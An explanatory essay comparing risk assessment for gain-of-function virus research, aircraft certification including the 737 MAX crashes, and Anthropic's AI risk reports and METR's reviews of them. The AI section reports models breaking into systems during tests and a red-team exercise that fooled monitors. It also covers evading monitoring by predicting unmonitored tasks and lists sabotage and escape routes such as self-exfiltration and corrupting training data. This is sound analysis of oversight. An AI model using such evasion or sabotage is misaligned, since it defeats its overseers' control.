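Gryphon mostly avoided the question of absolute risk, which Lipsitch and Fouchier had argued about. Nobody had collected good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes or become infected, so Gryphon's analysts had to borrow human error rates from other industries. They considered the resulting probabilities too uncertain to rely on and instead compared modified viruses with natural ones that laboratories already handled. If the same people handle both viruses in the same building, many of the unknown error rates affect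 both equally and cancel out in the comparison.

They found from this comparison that most changes would add little to the danger, but that making some viruses more transmissible, more deadly or better able to evade existing immunity could add a great deal. They had less success estimating the risk of deliberate misuse, because nobody can predict how often a thief or a disloyal employee will try to release a virus. They described the benefits of the research, such as better vaccines and earlier warning of pandemics, but did not quantify them.

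An agency can use relative risk to choose between two experiments, but not to decide whether either is acceptable. A modified virus ten times as dangerous as its natural relative is no cause for concern if the natural one would escape once in 33 billion years. But if the natural one would start a pandemic once in 10,000 years, the modified one would start one every 1,000 years. Gryphon's analysts could not tell the government which case applied.

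### Who must assess the risk now

In December 2017, the US government ended its pause on funding experiments that could make certain viruses more transmissible or deadly, and began requiring a special review before the Department of Health and Human Services funded them. Under a broader policy published in May 2024, scientists first had to check whether the policy covered their project. If it did, their institution had to weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks. The funding agency then had to approve the work, but the policy did not require anyone to calculate a probability.

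The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. In the meantime, agencies had to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. The order also ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Researchers or institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

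The order defines dangerous research by what it might produce and sets no threshold for how likely an accident must be. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, and scientists disputed whether some of them were dangerous. The new policy was due in September 2025 but had still not been issued at the start of 2026.

These rules mostly do not cover privately funded work. The order gave the science office 180 days to write a strategy for controlling and tracking that work, and to propose new laws where the government lacked the power to act. That deadline passed in November 2025, also without a published strategy.

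A separate federal programme does cover private laboratories, but only if they handle pathogens or toxins on an official list. The list includes the 1918 influenza virus and highly dangerous bird flu viruses. A laboratory that holds anything on the list must register, accept inspections, base its security plan on a risk assessment of its site, and get permission for certain experiments. Seasonal influenza is not on the list, so a company using its own money could begin trying to make it more dangerous without first showing a federal agency any estimate of the risk.

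## Passenger aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers face stricter rules than private laboratories because they can't sell an airliner until they have satisfied a regulator. In the United States, they must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which under FAA guidance means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the 737 MAX complied with the rules. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

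### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure for the supersonic airliner Concorde, whose certification began in the 1960s. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance to manufacturers, gives their reasoning:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, such as its controls or electrical power. A new aircraft should therefore have at most one such accident per 10 million hours.
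3. To check that total, somebody would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results. The regulators avoided this by assuming that no more than 100 kinds of failure could destroy the aircraft, and they gave each an equal share of the risk.

One in 10 million divided by 100 is one in a billion. In *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European version of the guidance, regulators acknowledged that they had assumed 100 "arbitrarily". An aircraft with 500 such failures, each exactly at the limit, would be five times as dangerous as they intended.

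Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a kind of failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. With 100 kinds of failure, each at this one-in-a-billion limit, the fleet would lose about ten aircraft.

The FAA adopted the one-in-a-billion figure in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service. The figure appears only in guidance, and the FAA does not treat it as a forecast of the accident rate. A manufacturer can't rely on a calculation that meets the figure if experience shows that the failure happens.

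### How severity determines the proof

The manufacturer starts by listing what each system does and asking what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. Engineers then put each of these "failure conditions" into a class according to the harm it could cause. The class determines both the highest acceptable probability and how much evidence the manufacturer needs:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Usual evidence |
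|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | A review of the design, with no calculation |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Often a comparison with similar systems, or an analysis without numbers |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to cope | About 1 in 10 million | Detailed analysis, usually with numbers |
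| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | Detailed analysis, plus proof that no single failure can cause it |

For the two worst classes, engineers usually draw fault trees like those for reactors. But the ban on single failures applies whatever a fault tree shows. Even if a part breaks only once in 10 billion hours, its failure alone must not destroy the aircraft. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force when Boeing designed the MAX, already told manufacturers to assume that any single part could fail on any flight. To cover common-cause failures, the current version also counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

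Pilots complicate the classification, because a failure that would destroy an unattended aircraft may be harmless if the crew reacts correctly. The FAA does not think anyone can reliably calculate how often crews make mistakes. Its guidance lets the manufacturer assume that the crew will respond correctly if they can be expected to recognise the problem and the response would not overload them. That assumption can move a failure from "catastrophic" to "major", which raises the permitted probability 10,000-fold and removes the ban on single failures.

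### Why testing cannot prove the figure

A record without failures puts an upper bound on a machine's failure rate, as it did for the collider risks. After n failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n per hour, because a machine with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance, e^(−3), of running that long without a failure. After 3,000 failure-free hours, the bound is 1 in 1,000 per hour. A bound of one in a billion per hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The same arithmetic applies to tests of an AI model.

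Even a large fleet in service can't supply that much evidence quickly. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need a century without a failure.

For parts that wear out, engineers can estimate the chance of catastrophe as reactor analysts do, by measuring how often each part fails and multiplying the probabilities of independent failures. Software instead fails in situations that its designers handled wrongly. Two copies of a program contain the same mistake, so they will fail together.

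Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, looked for a way around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used an even stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies of a program that just met this target would wait about 114,000 years, on average, to see one failure.

Butler and Finelli then considered whether testers could save time by fixing errors as they found them and extrapolating from the improvement. Each remaining error is usually rarer than the last, so it takes longer to find. They calculated that, for six experimental programs, finding the last error before reaching the target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

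Developers can also have three teams write the same program separately and let the majority decide each output. If each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, two or more will fail together about once in 93 million hours, provided they fail independently. If all three always fail together, the system will fail about once in 280 hours. Butler and Finelli cited an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent versions would have. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others, so that different teams tend to get the same ones wrong.

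### What else counts as evidence

Besides testing, manufacturers follow strict rules for writing and checking software, add backups, and reuse designs with a long record of safe service. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that these measures should increase confidence, but not by nearly enough. If a method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects and we know nothing else about it, a standard formula puts its chance of succeeding on the next at 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the new software will miss its target.

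The aviation industry's software standard, DO-178, therefore sets no failure probability for software. It calls for more careful development and checking when an error could do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators demanded an extremely low probability of failure, then accepted weaker evidence because nobody could prove it. British regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depends on computers to fly, although *Design for Validation* quotes one of their senior officials admitting that they could not fully verify its software.

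Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was more hopeful. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the results depend on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the testers can recognise a wrong answer. They also complained that the industry still collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices worked.

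Airliners crash so rarely that these practices must work well on the whole. The low crash rate is weaker evidence that any particular new system is safe, especially one that behaves differently from its predecessors. Tests and reviews usually check software against its specification, so they can miss a mistake in the specification itself, which was the problem with the MAX.

### MCAS and its one sensor

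The 737 MAX was a more fuel-efficient version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s, partly so that airlines would not have to pay for much extra pilot training. It therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

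MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and also needed a signal from an instrument that measured the forces on the aircraft. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and removed the need for the second signal, so one faulty sensor could set it off. If the pilots corrected the aircraft, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

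Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Boeing kept that classification after making the system more powerful, so the FAA's ban on single failures did not apply. Although Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, a Boeing official later told the American Airlines pilots' union that the system did have a backup, because "the function and trained pilot are part of the system", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

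The limit for a "major" failure is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, MCAS could malfunction 30 times a year and still meet that limit. That would be acceptable if pilots always recovered. If 1 crew in 100 failed to recover, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every three years.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and react within about four seconds, as FAA guidance suggested for a stabiliser that moves on its own. But in late 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react to such a malfunction in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but it could find no record of having told the FAA. The MAX's chief engineer said he learned of the test only in 2020. One slow response isn't enough to estimate how often pilots would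 fail to react in time, but it was a good reason not to assume that they always would.

The NTSB also found that Boeing's simulator tests covered an MCAS malfunction but not the warnings that a faulty sensor would cause along with it. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crews also received warnings about speed and altitude.

On 28 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew work out that they should cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft without a third pilot. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

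### Delegated certification

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so Congress allows it to delegate much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. These employees act on the FAA's behalf, but the company still pays them, so they have a conflict of interest. The FAA can then concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous, but only if the manufacturer tells it which parts those are.

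Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a change to an existing system. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 expansion of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements said they did not. Also in 2016, Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training staff about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

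The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. The panel thought FAA experts would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had known all the details. Delegation made closer scrutiny less likely, but so did the split between groups inside the FAA, since some FAA staff knew about the change.

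### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

According to Good Morning America, FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that the 737 MAX fleet would have more than 15 further crashes over its life of about 45 years if Boeing did not change MCAS. They assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft and that 99 out of 100 crews would handle a malfunction correctly.

If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, 15 crashes would mean one crash per 24 million flight hours. That rate is about 40 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The FAA nevertheless let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which a Boeing official had said might take "six weeks-ish". The FAA had already issued an emergency order reminding pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved on its own, but the order did not mention MCAS.

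Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, later defended the decision to the House committee's staff. They asked whether the discoveries after the first crash, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, had seriously concerned him. He said they had not, because the cockpit design assumed that pilots would intervene.

The decision looks less reckless if the wait was going to be short. Only about 300 MAXs were flying, so the FAA's estimate implied a chance of between 1% and 2% of another crash in the next 19 weeks. But on 10 March 2019, just under 19 weeks after the first crash, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but its estimate was more likely too low, because its analysts had little reason to think that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

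By then the MAX had crashed twice in roughly a million flight hours, about twice the rate of severe accidents from all causes that British regulators used as their starting point in the 1960s. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after most other countries had done so.

### What the inquiries found

Indonesian investigators identified nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about pilots, but also a badly calibrated replacement sensor and mistakes by the airline's crew and maintenance staff. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS for the Ethiopian Airlines crash in their final report, published in December 2022. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but thought the investigators had paid too little attention to how the crew flew the aircraft.

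After the first crash, Boeing had also pointed to the pilots' actions. Better flying might have saved both aircraft, as it had saved the Lion Air flight on 28 October. But the safety assessment was still wrong to treat a correct response from the pilots as certain.

The House committee's Democratic staff blamed the two 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). They argued that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was broken.

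The 1988 guidance would have ruled out the single-sensor design if Boeing had classified an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic. But one assumption about pilots could put a deadly failure into a milder class, and the FAA did not have the information to challenge that assumption.

Boeing replied that it had "learned many hard lessons", and the FAA promised to work with Congress on improvements, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Boeing also said that its work on the revised design had included 1,300 test flights. By the 3/n rule, 1,300 flights without an MCAS failure would show only that MCAS fails less than about once in 430 flights. The design changes are better evidence of safety. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't overpower the pilots. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in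 November 2020.

### The 2020 law and the new FAA rules

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. It also gives the FAA more control over which company employees may act on the agency's behalf. In response to one section, the FAA asked manufacturers to document more clearly how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond.

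The law also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and checking whether the precautions against them work. Large airlines already had to have one, and the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to aircraft manufacturers, smaller carriers and air tour operators.

In August 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* changed the main rule on catastrophic failures. The rule now explicitly bans catastrophic failures with a single cause, which the FAA had previously covered in guidance. European regulators had adopted changes in October 2003 from the same recommendations, according to NIST's *FAA Advisory Circular 25.901-1*.

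The rule also covers faults that can stay hidden for many flights, such as a broken backup that nobody notices until the main system fails. Manufacturers must eliminate these faults where practical. If they can't, and one further failure would be catastrophic, they must limit both the chance that the hidden fault is present and the chance of the further failure. For example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup is already broken, the main system may fail no more than about once in a million hours, which keeps the combined chance to about one in a billion per hour.

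The FAA guidance published with the rule asks manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can be expected to respond in time. In complicated cases, they may have to confirm this in a simulator or in flight. If pilots might be too slow, the manufacturer must consider what would happen and decide whether to change the design. A manufacturer that followed this advice would have had to take the 2012 simulator result seriously. But the FAA still considers the probability of pilot error impossible to calculate, so manufacturers can assume that pilots will respond correctly once they have made these checks.

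By 2026 the new rule had had little time to affect passenger aircraft, because manufacturers apply for certification years before an airliner enters service. If a manufacturer modifies an older aircraft, as Boeing did with the 737, the requirements depend on the rules under which the FAA first certified it and on how much the design has changed. Meanwhile, the FAA has begun to delegate more work to Boeing again. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume certifying some newly built MAX aircraft as safe to fly, a task the FAA had taken over in 2019.

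## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before it could sell the 737 MAX, but Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, largely decides for itself whether a new model is safe enough to use and sell. Since October 2025 it has published long risk reports in which it assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. They are the most detailed assessments of this kind from any AI developer. Much of their content concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims or dispositions that its developer did not intend and would reject. Anthropic called this risk "very low" in 2025 and "low" in August 2026, without giving a number either time.

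### The ratings from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling increasingly capable models, might later require one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers had been using for months. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the work, and METR agreed with the conclusion.

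The first full report under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, covered four threats:

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or leads to a loss of control | Very low |
| People with few resources use AI to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
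| Better-resourced groups use AI to make new kinds | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic reserved "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. It considered both the risk its models added beyond that from other developers' models and the risk if every developer behaved as it did. It also concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business let it do other useful things. Kaplan and Garrick would have approved of weighing the risk against a benefit, but Anthropic did the weighing itself and stood to gain from going ahead.

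In April, Anthropic (2026) published a separate report on Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The company rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low.

The next full report came out on 14 August and was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It focused on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic's staff used heavily but the company did not plan to release. This time Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low".

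### Why the rating rose

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that should have had no connection to the internet. None of these incidents was catastrophic, but they made Anthropic less sure of its reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the old, lower risk rating. Anthropic chose the higher rating to allow for the extra uncertainty, much as Ord and colleagues had recommended for colliders.

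Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report, "very low" without knowing about a January 2026 break-in that involved an early version of the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff first searched about 141,000 test records and found three other break-ins. They later realised that they had overlooked some records, which contained this fourth one. A much wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

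Anthropic also found a mistake in its defences against biological weapons. It uses filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did not apply them to some of its contractors' conversations for eleven months. The February rating for known weapons had relied partly on those filters. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic changed a February rating from "very low" to "low" in hindsight in the weapons section of its August report.

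The two misalignment ratings also measure slightly different things, because the February rating counted harm from a model's honest mistakes in high-stakes work, while the August rating excluded honest mistakes. The narrower definition should have lowered the rating, so the rise from "very low" to "low" may understate how much Anthropic's view had changed.

### How the August argument works

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) defines total risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models with safeguards in place. Anthropic sets aside misalignment that someone creates on purpose, which it rates as a low risk, and divides the rest into three types. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, so tests should reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would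 appear only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss.

For each type, the risk is a product of three terms:

Risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Adding the three products gives the total. Anthropic supports most of the terms with a numbered claim, in words:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
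|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low expected harm | Likely |

Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but it thinks they were mostly trying too hard to finish a task, which it does not expect to lead to catastrophe. It considers undetected pervasive misalignment very unlikely because earlier models trained in similar ways did not show it, the misalignment was easy to notice when researchers deliberately trained models to have it, and tests of the new models found no sign of it. The case against context-dependent misalignment is similar but weaker, since a model could pass every test and still have it.

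Anthropic's argument about safeguards expects that a model would usually need several attempts to cause serious harm, that some of those attempts would be on monitored tasks, and that staff would then fix the problem. Suppose monitoring catches 1 attempt in 4. If a model tries ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 94% (1 − 0.75^10). But a model that could tell which tasks were monitored might make all ten attempts on unmonitored ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring has gaps that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict.

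### Words instead of numbers

Anthropic doesn't give a number for any of the terms it uses for misalignment risk. Mowshowitz complains that it does not strictly define "very low", "low" or "medium", so readers can't tell how far apart they are.

The estimated risk depends heavily on what "very unlikely" means, and Anthropic's wording is consistent with both 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The February report's example of the harm is a 50% increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that this likelihood would otherwise be 5%, so the increase is 2.5 percentage points, and that "somewhat likely" to be prevented leaves 40% of the harm. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 100, the risk is 0.01 × 0.025 × 0.4, or 1 in 10,000. That is 800,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000, the risk is 1 in 1,000,000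 and the expected deaths fall to 8,000.

Anthropic did give numbers for new kinds of biological weapons. Mowshowitz reports these ranges:

- a 1% to 10% chance that each potential attacker tries to develop such a weapon
- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon.

Multiplying them gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. With ten potential attackers, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes. The highest is 400 times the lowest. These figures appear to describe the threat in general rather than the part Claude would add, so readers can't use them to work out what "low" means for Anthropic's own models. But Mowshowitz can use them to identify which estimates he disagrees with. He thinks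 those for the chances of an attempt and of an accidental release are too low.

For automated research, Anthropic says that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", although some staff have elsewhere given personal probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The lack of consensus is a fair reason not to publish a single figure, but a weaker reason not to publish a range, which would show how much the staff disagree.

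Rating risks in words also makes contradictions harder to spot. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be lower than any of its parts, so it could not have been "very low". He would be inclined to call it "medium".

### What models can do in secret

The first of Anthropic's eight claims does not appear in the formula, but most of the others depend on it. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do much to undermine its oversight without leaving evidence. If they did have such capabilities, the lack of evidence for dangerous misalignment would be much less reassuring, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail too.

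Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from tests, which show that current models are bad at solving complicated problems without writing down their reasoning, keeping secrets out of the reasoning they do write down, and disguising what they do. A model that was good at these things might recognise a test and hide its abilities, although research into what happens inside the models gives some reassurance.

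The models' written reasoning is also less reliable evidence than it used to be. Anthropic disclosed that its training system had accidentally scored the models partly on this reasoning, in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well but doesn't reveal its plans.

In a progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers tested the monitoring by spending weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This supports Anthropic's conclusion, but only as long as models have to write their plans down.

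A mistake about covert abilities would affect several terms at once, like a common-cause failure in a reactor. In the invented example above, the chance of pervasive misalignment that safeguards do not stop is 0.4% (0.01 × 0.4). Now suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that models have strong covert abilities, and that if they do, the probability of pervasive misalignment is 20% and safeguards stop none of it. That possibility alone contributes 1% (0.05 × 0.2), more than twice the original figure.

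### METR's verdict on misalignment

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

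If METR is right about why the rating is low, it will not stay low for long on its own, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable and each improvement removes some of the evidence for safety. This differs from aviation, where building a new airliner does not weaken the safety case in this way.

The review was less thorough than regulators' reviews of reactors. The reviewers described it as "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed passages or vetoed publication, but it did neither.

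### The early warning on automated research

METR had already criticised how Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research. METR noted that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members for the February report, because Claude had become too good for most of the company's tests. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had all agreed that Claude could not do the work, about one in six of their colleagues might have disagreed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

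In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because nobody had reported Claude automating an important field in the months since its release. Lewis's group had likewise criticized the Reactor Safety Study's evidence without concluding that reactors were more dangerous than the study estimated.

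By August, Anthropic had better evidence. One new test measured how often a model could find the cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

Anthropic has also set a threshold for this risk, which would be crossed if AI made AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI began to help. Crossing it would be an early warning, because Anthropic worries most about a far more extreme scenario, in which AI systems keep improving their successors and progress equivalent to a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in scale happens within a year. Anthropic said in August that it had not crossed the threshold but was less confident of this than before.

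METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR also studied how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase. The result does not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which counts only the part of the increase that comes from AI. For example, if progress had doubled and AI accounted for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast.

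Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if faster progress is the danger, but removing the evidence also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets. METR was still able to state what kinds of evidence were missing, and it warned that much of the removed material could be interpreted in several ways.

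### Is the list of dangers complete?

Anthropic assessed misalignment by looking at eight ways it could lead to catastrophe. A model might:

1. do poor work across much of Anthropic's safety research
2. undermine particular safety projects
3. hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit
4. corrupt the training data of later models
5. copy itself to outside computers and operate there
6. run inside Anthropic without permission and remain hidden
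7. interfere with research at other AI developers
8. interfere with decisions in major governments.

Anthropic claims that this list of eight dangers is sufficient. Mowshowitz finds it useful but disagrees that dealing with these eight shows that the rest are under control. Anthropic chose the eight and then designed safeguards against them, so its success with them is little evidence that it could handle a danger nobody anticipated. He also thinks the list focuses too much on deliberate sabotage. A model could do great damage while pursuing an ordinary task, and he argues that recent failures at OpenAI looked more like that.

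Reactor analysts could compare their lists with thousands of reactor-years of operation, and they still missed important causes. Anthropic has only a few years of experience, with models it replaces every few months. The break-ins during security tests were partly a surprise of this kind, because they raised the overall rating without fitting clearly into any of the eight categories. Anthropic can reply that every risk assessment needs a list, and that several of its categories are broad enough to cover many different events. It also lists sudden changes in larger models and undetected kinds of misalignment among the limitations of its argument.

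### Is METR independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot of money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who once ran that funder, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote its 2025 pilot report. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

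Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that companies give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, and compared this to regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because METR, unlike bank supervisors, has no legal powers.

The best evidence in METR's favour is what it has published. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, pointed out a counting error and disagreed about a threshold, which a reviewer trying to please a friend would be unlikely to do. Its agreements now also come with disclosures about what Anthropic removed. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion on risk in each of these reviews, so nobody knows what would happen if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous. The objection about legal power is harder to answer than the one about friendships,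 because even a reviewer with no ties to Anthropic could not stop a release.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A different reviewer would not solve either problem. She therefore thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor can check whether a company has kept a rule, but has to make another judgement to check whether a risk is "low".

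### Do the assessments come before release?

Mostly they do not. Anthropic publishes test results for each model when it releases it, but the full assessments of risk have usually followed:

| Report | Published | Models in use by then |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 28 October 2025, with evidence mostly up to 20 August | Opus 4 and 4.1, on sale for months |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | February 2026 | Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had just launched |
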